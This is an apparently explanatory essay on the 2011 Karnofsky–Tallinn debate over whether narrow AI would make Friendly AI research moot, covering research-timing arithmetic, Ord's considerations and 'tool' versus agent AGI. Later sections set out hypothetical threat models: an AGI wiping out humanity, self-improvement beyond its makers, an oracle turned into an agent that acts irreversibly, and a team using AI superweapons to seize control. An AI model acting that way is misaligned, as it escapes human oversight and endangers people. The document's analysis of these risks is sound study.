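# Could narrow AI make Friendly AI research unnecessary?

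## The 2011 argument that narrow AI would make Friendly AI research moot

Friendly AI is an older name for highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals are good for people. The term was used by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit he helped found, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. People in the field now mostly speak of alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. The two overlap, but Friendly AI research also had to settle which goals are good, a question alignment research often leaves open. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that SIAI's research would very probably turn out to be "moot", meaning irrelevant or redundant, because he expected narrow AI to overtake it.

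Narrow AI is very capable in some domains and incapable in others, such as a chess program or a route planner. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. SIAI's case for its research was about AGI, and Karnofsky set out that case as he understood it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. In his account, someone may build an AGI within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and it will act to raise the score. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world, and people will not be able to stop it. What people value is a tiny part of what is possible, so unless the designers take great care, the utility function will fail to capture it, and the AGI will wipe out humanity or do something worse. Somebody therefore has to work out in advance how to specify a utility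 function that fits what people want. Karnofsky called the hoped-for result "Friendliness theory".

How far in advance Friendly AI theory is needed depends partly on whether there is a hard takeoff, in which AI capability rises from modest to overwhelming too fast for people to react. If capability rises slowly, people can watch early systems go wrong and fix them. In a hard takeoff they get no second attempt, so the theory has to exist beforehand.

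### How the exchange came about

Karnofsky (2011) published notes of his February interview with SIAI staff that year. The institute was spending around $500,000 a year. Its staff were writing papers, recruiting, and working on theoretical questions such as how to build a system that keeps modifying its own source code while holding a constant goal. Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI was a risk to humanity's existence and that a friendly one, if somebody could build it first, would do astronomical good, but he doubted that this team's work would help bring that about.

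The staff pointed Karnofsky to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to SIAI's ideas and had found none. Tallinn was by then one of the institute's larger donors. *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, Michael Anissimov's notice on SIAI's blog, announced that Tallinn and another donor would match other people's gifts until 20 January 2011. Karnofsky told the staff that talking with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind.

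Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, with Dario Amodei also on the call, and then argued by email until 24 June. They published the whole exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Amodei now leads Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and the projects he now recommends include training AIs to work as alignment researchers. Tallinn has continued to support the study of existential risk with his own money (Effective Altruism Global, 2018).

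### One premise and two routes

On the phone, Karnofsky said he expected that in any domain, a human working with a computer would surpass unaided human ability before a computer did so alone. He then applied this idea to two domains.

One domain was the understanding of intelligence itself. In this "research route," human-computer teams get better at this before anyone builds an AGI. They then have new tools for thinking about AGI design, and whatever SIAI worked out with the tools of 2011 is out of date. The other domain was the development of very powerful technologies. In this "control route," a human-computer team gets such a technology first, and the situation in which SIAI expected its theory to matter may never occur.

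Karnofsky described both routes most fully in an email of 15 June. Tallinn had asked how powerful teams with narrow AI could become and whether they could block the arrival of AGI, which he thought possible but less likely than not. Karnofsky answered that blocking AGI was only one way to make SIAI's work moot. On the research route, a team could apply its powers to the questions SIAI was studying and very quickly produce everything SIAI had produced "and far more", without needing to take control of anything. On the control route, the team would develop superweapons, gain control of the world's resources, and stop the development of other AIs.

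He added that he found it hard to imagine things going otherwise. He thought SIAI's work would matter only if somebody built an AI that was self-improving, competent in all domains and able to act on its own, and did so before any team existed that could make the work unnecessary by either route. In a second email that day, he generalised this into a rule about knowledge that nobody will need until far in the future.

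Karnofsky later explained that he meant "far" in terms of technology more than years. Tallinn gave at least a 10 percent chance to AGI within two decades, and Karnofsky found that estimate reasonable enough. He claimed that many revolutionary narrow AIs would come before AGI, even if AGI came soon.

### What Tallinn answered

Tallinn did not deny that either route was possible, but he said that after allowing for them he still put the probability of a hard takeoff this century "in double digits". He also put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to a man with a terminal disease, who does not ask whether now is the ideal time to look for a cure.

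These estimates do not have to contradict Karnofsky's. A 10% probability is in double digits, but it leaves a 90% chance of some other outcome, which many people would call very likely. Karnofsky seems to have seen this. By the end he thought that he and Tallinn differed mainly over how to quantify uncertainty, how to act on low probabilities, and how people would be likely to use a given kind of AI, and much less over computer science. So they disagreed partly about what a donor should do about a one-in-ten danger when the work on it will probably come to nothing.

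On 21 June Tallinn wrote that to be confident a team with narrow AI would supersede SIAI, one needs a very plausible scenario in which such a team comes into being. "We can't just postulate it", he wrote, any more than we can postulate that an asteroid will hit the earth this afternoon. He also worried that the narrow-AI developers he had talked to were usually unaware of the safety problem. Those who did know of it had often learned of it through SIAI.

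Karnofsky replied the same day that there were many plausible scenarios, and he gave two. A specialised "philosopher AI", superhuman at philosophy and capable of nothing else, could quickly overtake SIAI's existing work. Or an AI specialised in psychology and social science might demonstrate that Friendliness theory would have practically no effect on what the eventual builders of AGI do.

This is only half of what Tallinn had asked for. Both examples describe what a tool would do once it existed, but they don't explain why somebody would build a superhuman philosopher before an AGI, whether a machine could be superhuman at philosophy and remain narrow, or who would think to ask it about Friendliness. On 22 June, Tallinn proposed setting aside the role of narrow AI to concentrate on another disagreement, about whether the first AGI would only report its predictions and leave all action to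 people. Most of the remaining emails are about that.

The claim that Karnofsky considered most probable received the least examination. He put it most strongly in his email of 22 June, where he wrote that "the overwhelmingly likely case" was that a team of humans and narrow AIs would make SIAI's work moot before anyone developed AGI. In the same line he wrote that he and Tallinn simply had different intuitions about this. He never gave a number, and he had explained the day before that putting figures on probabilities he had little sense of could make his message less clear. When Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position on 24 June, he mentioned narrow AI only as a possible disaster, in a list of disruptive events that he set aside along with asteroids and nuclear war. Karnofsky corrected him, writing that narrow AI was the most likely thing to make SIAI's work moot, and that it might do so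 simply by contributing to Friendliness research, without any catastrophe.

A year later, in his essay on the institute, Karnofsky repeated the argument but changed it somewhat. He kept the research route, in which specialised AIs might improve people's ability to prepare for AGI so much that any earlier theory becomes useless. He made the control route milder. It now involves tools that make the world unrecognisable from the standpoint of 2012, rather than a team with superweapons. This time he also gave a figure, a probability of over 90 percent that SIAI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up looking nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. That figure covers irrelevance from any cause, so it is not his estimate for narrow AI alone.

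### Amodei's separate doubt

Amodei spoke only a few times on the call, and he raised a different objection. He said that Google, Facebook or a similar company might have insights over the next few years that changed everyone's view of what intelligent systems are, and he wondered whether SIAI's questions would still be relevant afterwards. Tallinn thought such companies were unlikely to do this, with the possible exception of Google, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI startups instead. In any case, he thought the stakes were too high to wait, and he compared the situation to trying to defuse a bomb.

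Amodei answered that he doubted the bomb analogy itself. He thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they most likely "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". There might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what SIAI imagined, and the steps people took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. In Karnofsky's gentler version, there is a bomb, but nobody present knows anything about bombs, and a bomb squad may or may not be on its way. The ideas of the people present are unlikely to help the squad if it comes.

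Amodei's doubt does not depend on narrow AI. It could be right even if specialised tools never become good at philosophy and nobody gains control of anything. It also gives no reassurance about the danger, which could be real even if researchers have the wrong picture of it. In his closing email, Karnofsky adopted the doubt as "another very strong possibility" beside the narrow-AI scenario. If it is correct, early research fails because it is about the wrong subject, and better tools would only make this clear sooner.

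### The reply on LessWrong

By the end of August 2011, readers were discussing the exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many of SIAI's supporters wrote, in a thread titled *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*. One commenter listed several objections, ending with the narrow-AI argument. The commenter did not find it clear how powerful teams would make SIAI's work moot, and wrote that controlling the world "doesn't give insight about what to do with it ..." Another item on the list made the same point about an unscrupulous ruler, who after taking over the world would still have to work out what to do next and how to avoid destroying it.

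A second commenter thought this missed Karnofsky's meaning, and took him to mean that working out how to make a Friendly AI might be "so much easier to do in the future", with help from advanced narrow AI, that it was not worth investing much in it now.

Both commenters had a basis in what Karnofsky wrote, but they were discussing different routes. The reply applies to the control route, where a team could gain superweapons without learning what a good future looks like. The answer defends the research route, in a weaker form than Karnofsky's. He had said that the later team would outdo everything SIAI had done, while the commenter says only that the work would become easier. The answer therefore doesn't rebut the reply's objection to the control route. Nor does the reply by itself undermine the research route, where the team's purpose is to gain the insight in question. Whether the reply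 succeeds against the control route depends on what a team in control would still have to decide.

### What "moot" can mean

Much of this misunderstanding comes from the word "moot." Karnofsky used it for at least four situations, which have different implications for whether to fund the research.

The work may be *duplicated*, meaning that later researchers with better tools reproduce all of it without having relied on it. The research route requires this in Karnofsky's full-strength version. Somebody still has to do the research before AGI arrives, so only the early copy is wasted. But the later team has to know that there is a problem to work on, and early work that causes the later work is not redundant. Tallinn's remark about developers who had heard of the danger only through SIAI is therefore a real difficulty. One LessWrong commenter who found the philosopher AI persuasive sensibly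 separated identifying the problem from the rest of SIAI's work, saying that it was 99 percent of SIAI's value and that SIAI had already done it. Tallinn had said on the phone that pointing out the problem was by far the institute's most important contribution. If they are right, duplication threatens the value of the theory that SIAI still hoped to produce, but not of the warning it had already given.

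The skills people gain from Friendly AI research may also remain useful even if narrow AI makes the results obsolete. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that Tallinn had not challenged the assumption that Friendly AI expertise would be useless for an AGI that only makes suggestions. Yudkowsky was writing about that kind of AGI, not narrow AI, but a similar point applies to the research route. Someone has to judge whether the philosopher AI's answers are any good, and a person who has worked on the questions for years might be better placed to do it.

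Friendly AI research may be cheaper later, because the same money would buy much more progress once better tools exist. This claim is weaker than duplication, since it allows the early results to keep some of their value. The second LessWrong commenter had it in mind, and the research route can rely on it if full duplication looks too ambitious. It would probably have been enough reason for a donor in 2011 to give elsewhere. But its strength depends on how likely the better tools are to arrive in time. Tallinn's terminal patient illustrates the problem: a cheaper cure next decade is worth little to someone who may die this year.

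The work may be *irrelevant because the danger has gone*. The control route depends on this sense of irrelevance. Of the three things Karnofsky listed under that route, only stopping the development of other AIs removes the danger, since superweapons and control of the world's resources do not do so on their own. Even then, the team in control must either refrain from building an AGI or already know how to build a safe one, and in the second case somebody has done Friendly AI research. This is the only sense in which the research becomes unnecessary for everyone, rather than something other people do later or better.

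Finally, those who build AGI may *never use* the work. Karnofsky's social-science AI was supposed to demonstrate this, and he had argued for it without any such machine in an email of 26 May. He wrote that if he were greedy and possessed an AGI, he would not trust Friendliness research even if it were available, because he did not think anyone could be confident enough that an AGI which had modified itself beyond recognition would stay friendly. Neither route needs this sense of "moot". If AGI's builders are going to ignore the theory, that is already true before anyone builds a narrow AI clever enough to prove it. In the other three senses, somebody else does the work, the work becomes easier and is done in time if all goes well, or the danger has gone and no work is needed. But if builders ignore the theory, the research is moot while the AGI is still as dangerous as SIAI feared, so the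 builders must be influenced in some other way. Karnofsky drew that conclusion himself in 2012, when he recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe AIs.

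## When waiting for better tools beats working now

The research route rests on a rule about timing. In his second email of 15 June 2011, part of the correspondence he and Tallinn published, Karnofsky wrote that anyone developing knowledge that will be useful only in the very distant future is probably wasting their time, because somebody will probably build a tool, such as a narrow AI, that produces it much more efficiently before it becomes relevant. It seemed to him that anyone aiming at knowledge that will be useful only once society can build an AGI was "almost guaranteeing" this outcome. On the phone in May, he had compared SIAI's work to designing Facebook before anybody used the Internet, or even before the computer existed.

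Tallinn objected to talk of guarantees and asked for probabilities. Karnofsky replied that he meant about the highest probability he was willing to assign on such questions. He measured how "far" off AGI is more by technology than by years, so waiting for better tools can beat working now even if AGI is only a decade away, provided that tools improve a great deal in that decade and early work adds little to what people later do with them.

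### The wait calculation

Astronomers had already worked out a version of the rule for computers. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when somebody with a fixed budget and a long calculation should put off buying the machine. (A footnote admits that the paper took two days to write.) They assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. If the calculation would take N months on today's machine, then somebody who waits s months before buying will finish after

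s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting to buy a computer delays the start of a calculation but shortens the run. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a calculation that would take less than 18/ln 2 months today, or about 26, finishes soonest if started at once. For a longer calculation that would take N months today, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, and the run then always takes 26 months. For example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months today finishes a little over three months sooner if the buyer waits a year before buying the computer.

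*Simulations* (2012) gives the same rule for scientific simulations, but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) described growth as still high but gradually slowing, and cautiously predicted that this slower growth could last another 20 years. If the faster machines don't come, anyone who waited for them has lost that time.

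Waiting wins in this calculation because the buyer in Gottbrath and his colleagues' example gets one computer and never upgrades it, so starting early means doing all the work on a slower machine. Researchers who start now can take up each new tool as it appears, so an early start can make them finish sooner but never later. A donor is more like the computer buyer, because money spent on salaries in 2011 buys work at the 2011 pace and can't be spent again when the pace is higher. The calculation therefore gives a donor more reason to wait than it gives a researcher.

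### The same calculation for a research field

Suppose that a research problem would take W years at the field's present pace, that tools double the pace every D years, and that work starts in year s. The pace in year t is then 2^(t/D) times today's. Adding up the work from year s onwards, the field finishes in the year T that solves

(D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 2^(s/D)) = W.

Karnofsky's rule can be illustrated with a problem that would take 30 years at today's pace and tools that double the pace every year. Both numbers are only illustrative, and the doubling rate favors Karnofsky's argument. The field would finish 4.45 years from now if it started immediately and 4.51 years from now if it waited a year, so the first year of work saves only about 24 days. In that year the field does what would take 1.44 years at today's pace, but by the end of the project it is working 22 times as fast as today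 and could do the same amount in 24 days.

The table compares this case with three others.

| Assumption | Finish if work starts now | Finish if work starts in a year | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles every year | 4.45 years | 4.51 years | 24 days |
| Pace doubles every five years | 11.84 years | 12.04 years | 75 days |
| Pace doubles every year, but the problem also needs six years of thinking that no tool shortens | 6 years | 7 years | 1 year |
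| Pace never rises | 30 years | 31 years | 1 year |

Even if the pace doubles only every five years, a year's delay postpones the finish by just 75 days. So the rule holds without very fast improvement in the tools, as long as they speed up all the work. In the third row, people also have to do six years of thinking that no tool shortens, alongside the other work. The field can't finish until both are done, so a year's delay postpones the finish by a full year. If the thinking takes less than about three and a half years, it makes no difference, because the other work still finishes last. If it takes more than about four and a half years, each day of delay postpones the finish by a whole day.

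Computing has this kind of limit too. Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the sequential part of a computation would by itself cap throughput (quoted in *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, 2017). Some sciences are limited by physical processes that nobody can speed up. A commenter on the 2025 forum essay *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* noted that much ageing research consists of collecting data about very slow processes, and that the more of this data people collect now, the easier it will be for AI to take over.

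It is less clear what would play this part in Friendly AI research. Karnofsky would presumably say that a philosopher AI would shorten the thinking too. To disagree, one has to name something that no machine, however clever, can do for people. The best candidate is probably understanding an argument well enough to rely on it, which takes people time.

The speed-up may also never come. If the chance of that is 20 percent, then in the first row of the table, the early year has an 80 percent chance of saving 24 days and a 20 percent chance of saving a full year, for an expected saving of about 92 days. Of these, 73 come from the case in which the tools fail. Most of the value of starting early therefore depends on an outcome that Karnofsky thought unlikely, and people who disagree about the value of early work may be disagreeing about how likely that outcome is.

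However, an earlier finish helps only if it comes before AGI arrives. If the tools fail, starting early moves the finish from year 31 to year 30, which doesn't help if somebody builds an AGI in year 15. It might still help if an unfinished theory is worth something, since the early starters would have done 15 years of the work by then instead of 14. In the fast case, with AGI in year 3, they would have done about 34 percent of the job, compared with 29 percent for those who waited.

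Saving 24 days also has a small value. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, finishing 24 days sooner raises the chance that the theory is ready in time by about a third of a percentage point. Someone who believes, as Tallinn did, that human survival may depend on having the theory in time could reasonably pay for that increase, unless the money would do more elsewhere. The arithmetic doesn't settle the two men's disagreement about how to act on low probabilities.

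### Ord's five considerations

The model treats research as an amount of work to be completed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked more broadly when an hour of work does the most good. Of the five considerations he discussed, only nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing what work will be useful, favours waiting.

Ord used "nearsightedness" to mean that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood or the best way to deal with it. He imagined somebody who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe and then learns that AI was not the most important risk, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the work anyway. She can't be blamed for not knowing, but she could have achieved more by working later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than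 a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because people might by then have built tools that made it easier. Karnofsky's rule and Amodei's doubt about SIAI's concepts are therefore both part of a larger case for waiting.

Course setting is more valuable when done early. If people are building up the wrong kind of expertise, for example, redirecting them sooner does more good. Self-improvement, by which Ord meant lasting gains in a person's or an organisation's abilities, is also more valuable early because there is more time to use those gains. Early growth can matter even more, because people who join a cause may recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour spent early on building a movement might well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

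Ord uses "serial depth" to describe work that has to go through many stages in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Serial depth, which the model represents as six years of thinking, also favours an early start, but Ord was less certain of this than of anything else on his list. The examples he knew from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most. If research is similar, serial depth makes no difference in the model, because it matters there only if the thinking takes at least three and a half years.

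Ord concluded that over the following decade people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on particular risks for later. He allowed for some early research, such as work to find out whether a risk is credible or to earn the subject enough academic respect to attract many more researchers. For SIAI in 2011, this favours warning AI developers about the problem over working on Friendly AI theory, because the warnings set a course and recruited people to follow it.

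Karnofsky's later history fits this division fairly well. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) describes how he went from being a sceptic about work on AI risk to being an advocate of it. He had first guessed that the relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry. As he got to know them, he came to think that no field had the relevant expertise, and that much of the attention to the problem was due to the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. If so, the people who gave early warnings did something that mainstream researchers were not about to do. But the old reason for doubt that he singled out in 2016 was the difference between AI that advises and AI that acts, and he didn't say that he had been wrong about narrow AI.

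In 2014, Ord used a survey of experts whose median estimates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and, among the most prominent researchers, 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. In 2026, *Broad Timelines* gave Ord's own forecast for AI able to transform the world, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range from 3 years to 100 years away. A threat 12 years away is easier to make out than one 30 years away, so nearsightedness is now a weaker reason to wait. Early growth also has less time to yield benefits. Ord still recommends that some people found research fields, do foundational research or train students, all of which take years to produce results and could be extremely valuable if AGI comes late.

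### How large the discount should be

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord also worked out how the prospect of AI help should affect the value of research now. He supposed a 50 percent chance that AI will do more than a hundred times as much work on a topic as people can do today, in time for it to matter, and a 50 percent chance that it will do almost none. Work done today would be worth less than 1 percent of its usual value in the first case and would keep its full value in the second, so its expected value falls by about half.

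Halving the value of a topic often doesn't change what a particular person should do, because their best project on it may easily be more than twice as good as their best project on another topic. At a 90 percent chance of massive help from AI, the value falls to about a tenth, a reduction Ord called quite strong. Karnofsky's "overwhelmingly likely" implies a chance of at least about 90 percent. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90 percent confident of massive help for most topics, because people outside the AI companies might not have access to the tools, or might need the answers earlier than expected, or AI might become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

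The discount means something different for a whole field than for one person. Suppose, as Ord does, that the value of each further unit of work on a topic is inversely proportional to the work already done. Then a topic with a 90 percent chance of being overtaken should still get a tenth of the work it would otherwise deserve. In 2011 Tallinn knew of between two and five research groups that took AGI safety seriously, depending on how one counted. If the problem would have deserved fifty such groups with no prospect of help from AI, then five was about right even at Karnofsky's level of confidence. Showing that SIAI was one group too many would have required a claim about how much total effort the problem deserved, as well as a claim about narrow AI.

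Ord accepts that early work matters mostly if AI help doesn't come, so people doing it should plan for that case. A researcher who expects abundant AI assistance may pick a project that is useless without it, which defeats the purpose of starting early. Ord also agrees that it could be important to influence whether the help comes at all, which may be a better use of a year than any particular piece of theory.

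### Whether early work adds or multiplies

The discussion so far has counted a year of human research and a year's worth of AI research toward the same total. The forum essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls this the additive model. In this model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and all that matters is whether people and AI together do enough. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge research that AI carries out, much as a professor supervises graduate students. How well they do this limits progress, so anything that improves their understanding raises the value of all the AI's work.

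Suppose people contribute 1 unit and AI contributes 99. If people double their contribution, the total rises from 100 to 101 when the contributions are added, but from 99 to 198 when they are multiplied. Karnofsky's rule fits the additive model, where the later tool reproduces everything the early researchers did, so their contribution no longer affects the result. Yudkowsky's remark about the value of Friendly AI expertise fits the multiplicative model.

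Early work overturns the rule only if it greatly speeds up later work, though. In the 30-year problem with tools that double the pace every year, suppose the first year of work also makes the field 10 percent faster in every later year, an advantage that people who start later never make up. The early year then saves about 69 days instead of 24, still far short of a year. To save a full year, the early work would have to make the field about twice as fast from then on, because a year of waiting doubles the pace anyway. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that understanding gained today could be worth ten times as much when AI is doing most of the research. If that is right, the case for waiting fails easily, but the essay offers the figure as an illustration and gives no measurement to support it.

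In the discussion under the essay, one commenter doubted that supervision would be a bottleneck for long. Somebody who wants AI to solve a particular problem could prepare by studying that problem or by working on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people check and control systems more capable than themselves. The commenter expected scalable oversight to help more, because it would let people use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe and would help with everybody's problems at once. Someone replied that expert estimates of the chance of disaster range from almost zero to almost one, so "same risk" means little until fundamental research makes such estimates meaningful. The first commenter answered that the relevant risk is that of a particular model in a particular use causing a particular catastrophe, and that experts should disagree much less about that.

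Both wanted people to prepare before the AI help arrives, but they disagreed about whether that preparation should be the research itself. If scalable oversight is the better preparation, the multiplicative model supports early work on safety in general, but not the kind of theory that SIAI was writing in 2011.

Another commenter reported getting value from language models only on questions whose answers they almost knew already, because otherwise they couldn't tell the right answer from the convincing wrong ones that usually came first. This is one person's experience with the models of the time, but it illustrates how the multiplication might work in practice. It also suggests that more AI work can make matters worse when the person directing it doesn't understand the subject.

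### Handing over unfinished work

Early research might also matter because AI could continue it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes this argument for research that people have no hope of finishing before powerful AI arrives. When AI becomes able to do alignment research, people will have to tell it what to work on. They can direct it towards a line of research only if that line already exists in an intelligible form, and the better they understand it, the better they can direct the AI. Without any partly developed lines of research, they would have to rely more heavily on the AI's own judgement about what is worth doing. The essay applies this especially to decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. SIAI's question about how a system can keep a constant goal while rewriting its own code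 was an early example.

Karnofsky expected powerful tools to make early theory worthless, but in this argument they make it worth starting on a theory that people could never complete by themselves. The argument works only if the AI is good at developing ideas but less good, or less trustworthy, at choosing them. Karnofsky's philosopher AI would be good at both, so anyone who had one could ask it where to begin.

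One commenter on the essay thought that an AI workforce would pursue only ideas that the leaders of AI companies respected, so researchers with an unfashionable theory should worry first about its credibility. Another replied that anyone can use a publicly available model for their own research, provided at least one leading company keeps selling access. Others doubted that this would last, because companies might keep their best models to themselves once those models became very useful for cyberattacks or earned more from internal use than from sales.

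The most damaging reply accepted the basic point but disputed how much it matters. The commenter wrote that giving a future AI half a paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing, but that every hour spent on the paper is an hour not spent on the safety of existing systems. The commenter guessed that short timelines make long-term theory about ten times less useful. If the theory is wrong, it could also mislead the AI. And researchers who already do this work have an obvious motive to believe that AI will finish it. These objections don't refute the handover argument, but a few clear pages on each promising idea might provide most of the benefit and would take far less than a career to write.

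People who expect help from AI can choose their projects with it in mind. One commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* recommended working now on three kinds of problem: those people must solve to use AI researchers safely; those AI will be slow to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions; and those that a few years of effort could turn into something AI can do quickly. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, may include a problem of the third kind. It could be hard to get AI to decide what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour, but once people have a definition, AI could search for explanations that meet it.

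Conversely, a researcher could leave large experiments that mostly need engineering until AI makes engineering easy. But it is hard to invent good concepts without doing any experiments, so some hands-on work is worth doing now even if a machine could do it better in a few years. Also, nobody can reliably predict which kinds of research AI will take over first. In 2011 Karnofsky's first example of a narrow AI was a superhuman philosopher, whereas Ord and the commenter on the additive and multiplicative models both think conceptual work may be among the last things to speed up.

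### Applying the discount to everything

If future AI help is a reason to discount some research now, it should be a reason to discount any research that AI could do later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* makes this argument against some people who work on alignment. It concerns research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). People often give this research a lower priority because they think that aligned AI can do it if alignment goes well, and that there is little hope of shaping the future if alignment goes badly.

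The essay replies that alignment researchers also plan to delegate their own work to AI. It says this is the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team and part of Anthropic's. According to the essay, many alignment researchers apparently expect companies to make AI behave well on tasks that people can evaluate, because they need to in order to sell it. On this view, AI that only makes predictions could then help with the tasks that people can't evaluate, with little risk of taking over. If both claims are true, AI will make a lot of present alignment work obsolete too.

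The essay lists three reasons for people to do some alignment research anyway. People need practice to recognise good work and to provide examples for training AI. Working on the problem also shows them how hard it is, and so whether to push for not deploying some kinds of AI at all. And if each generation of AI helps align the next, early mistakes could carry through the whole sequence. But all three reasons also apply to research on s-risks. The essay still grants that alignment work is probably more likely to make a difference than s-risk research, and claims only that people exaggerate the gap.

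One reader replied that they did discount the value of alignment work because of the prospect of AI help. That position is consistent, and it is close to Karnofsky's in 2011. It would be inconsistent to use that prospect as an argument against other people's research while exempting one's own.

The objection does not affect Karnofsky's comparison between SIAI and the charities GiveWell recommended. His rule concerned knowledge that nobody can use until much later, and a charity that prevents disease this year does not produce such knowledge. No future tool can save someone who has already died. For the same reason, the discount should be small for work that can only be done before the tools arrive. The essay's example of work that would be hard to delegate to AI is easing the race between AI companies.

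## Whether useful AI arrives before dangerous AI

Karnofsky's two routes work only if there is a period when AI is capable enough to help decisively but can't yet overpower people. Whether a team uses AI to redo SIAI's research or to gain a decisive technology, the team has to stay in control of that AI while using it.

Such a period could come about because AI stays narrow for a long time, very good at philosophy or engineering but very bad at taking power, or because people build general AI that only gives advice. Karnofsky relied mainly on narrow AI. In the emails that he and Tallinn published, his fallback was AI that only gives advice. If AGI appeared too suddenly for useful narrow AI to come first, he expected it to only report its conclusions, and he thought this would make SIAI's work moot as well.

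### An AGI that only reports

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the user change it but doesn't drive the car. He imagined an AGI that worked the same way for any goal, and in an email of 18 May 2011 he wrote out the program in a few lines of code. It has these steps:

1. The user describes a goal, and the program turns the description into a rule for scoring outcomes.
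2. The program takes an action from a list of all possible actions and predicts, from a fixed set of data, what would happen if somebody carried it out.
3. It scores the predicted outcome.
4. If the score is the highest so far, it stores the action and the score.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other action on the list.
6. It reports the action with the highest score, along with predictions for different times and conditions, so that the user can examine the plan.

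Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He pictured researchers working out how the human brain makes predictions and running the same procedure on better hardware. He pointed out that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own source code. Prediction might improve in the same way, so a sudden leap in capability need not produce a machine that acts or modifies itself.

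He didn't think this machine would be harmless. It would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about somebody using it to take over the world than about an accident. But he thought SIAI's theory would make little difference, because a greedy user would ignore Friendliness research, and the machine would be safe anyway with a well-meaning user who let other people check what he did.

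### Tallinn's three cases

Tallinn admitted that he had never considered a leap in prediction without self-improvement. A day later he had an answer, which divided such machines into three cases:

- **Too weak to matter.** The machine can't predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. It is then not really more powerful than its makers, and Tallinn would not call its arrival a takeoff.
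- **Self-improving.** The machine predicts the effects of such changes better than its developers can, and makes them to gain more power. This is the runaway process that SIAI feared.
- **Restrained.** The machine could improve itself but doesn't, because of safeguards or because it has no drive to do so.

Tallinn considered the restrained machine unstable because somebody could turn it into an agent just by connecting it to a trivial "master" program, which would repeatedly query the machine for the best step towards a goal and carry out that step. The agent could start rewriting itself or do something irreversible to the world. Tallinn's example was a master program that keeps querying the machine for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

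He also thought self-improvement was more likely than restraint, because developers would use early versions of their system to help write later ones. Karnofsky replied that this meant people working with tools, which is different from a machine rewriting itself unaided until it surpasses them. A program can teach itself chess because people know the rules and can let it play in simulation. Karnofsky argued that a program learning general intelligence by trial and error would seem to need a perfect simulation of the whole world. The builders would therefore have to understand intelligence themselves, and could then build the reporting machine directly.

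On 26 May Tallinn argued that the reporting AGI was either a narrow AI, safe only because it was far below human level at something crucial such as programming or predicting people, or a full oracle that seemed safe because he and Karnofsky had only imagined using it on narrow problems. Karnofsky accepted neither description. He thought a machine might be able to design superweapons but not improve its own method of prediction, since evolution had needed millions of years of trial and error to produce the human one. Even if the machine could improve itself, he thought a cautious owner might ask for the superweapons first, and he supposed that a week's lead over everybody else would be enough.

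That answer avoids the dilemma, but it removes the need for self-improvement only by assuming that the machine gives its owner overwhelming power within days. The period in which AI is useful and not itself a danger would then be very short, and its outcome would depend on who the owner was.

### Four conditions and a probability

On 22 June, Tallinn granted that a reporting AGI was possible in the way that an asteroid strike is possible. He then listed four things Karnofsky would have to show before that possibility counted against SIAI's work.

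| Tallinn's condition | Karnofsky's reply |
|---|---|
| The first AGI is overwhelmingly likely to be a reporting one. | It is. Practically all software makes suggestions and leaves the action to people, so others must explain why AGI would be different. |
| People are very unlikely to use it, by accident or on purpose, to create another kind of AGI. | They are unlikely to do this if it is unsafe, and the machine would be useful enough without it. |
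| Making predictions has no side effects. | People predict the results of actions without performing them, and a computer can calculate a formula without interfering in the world. |
| No significant part of SIAI's current work applies to it. | Agreed. |

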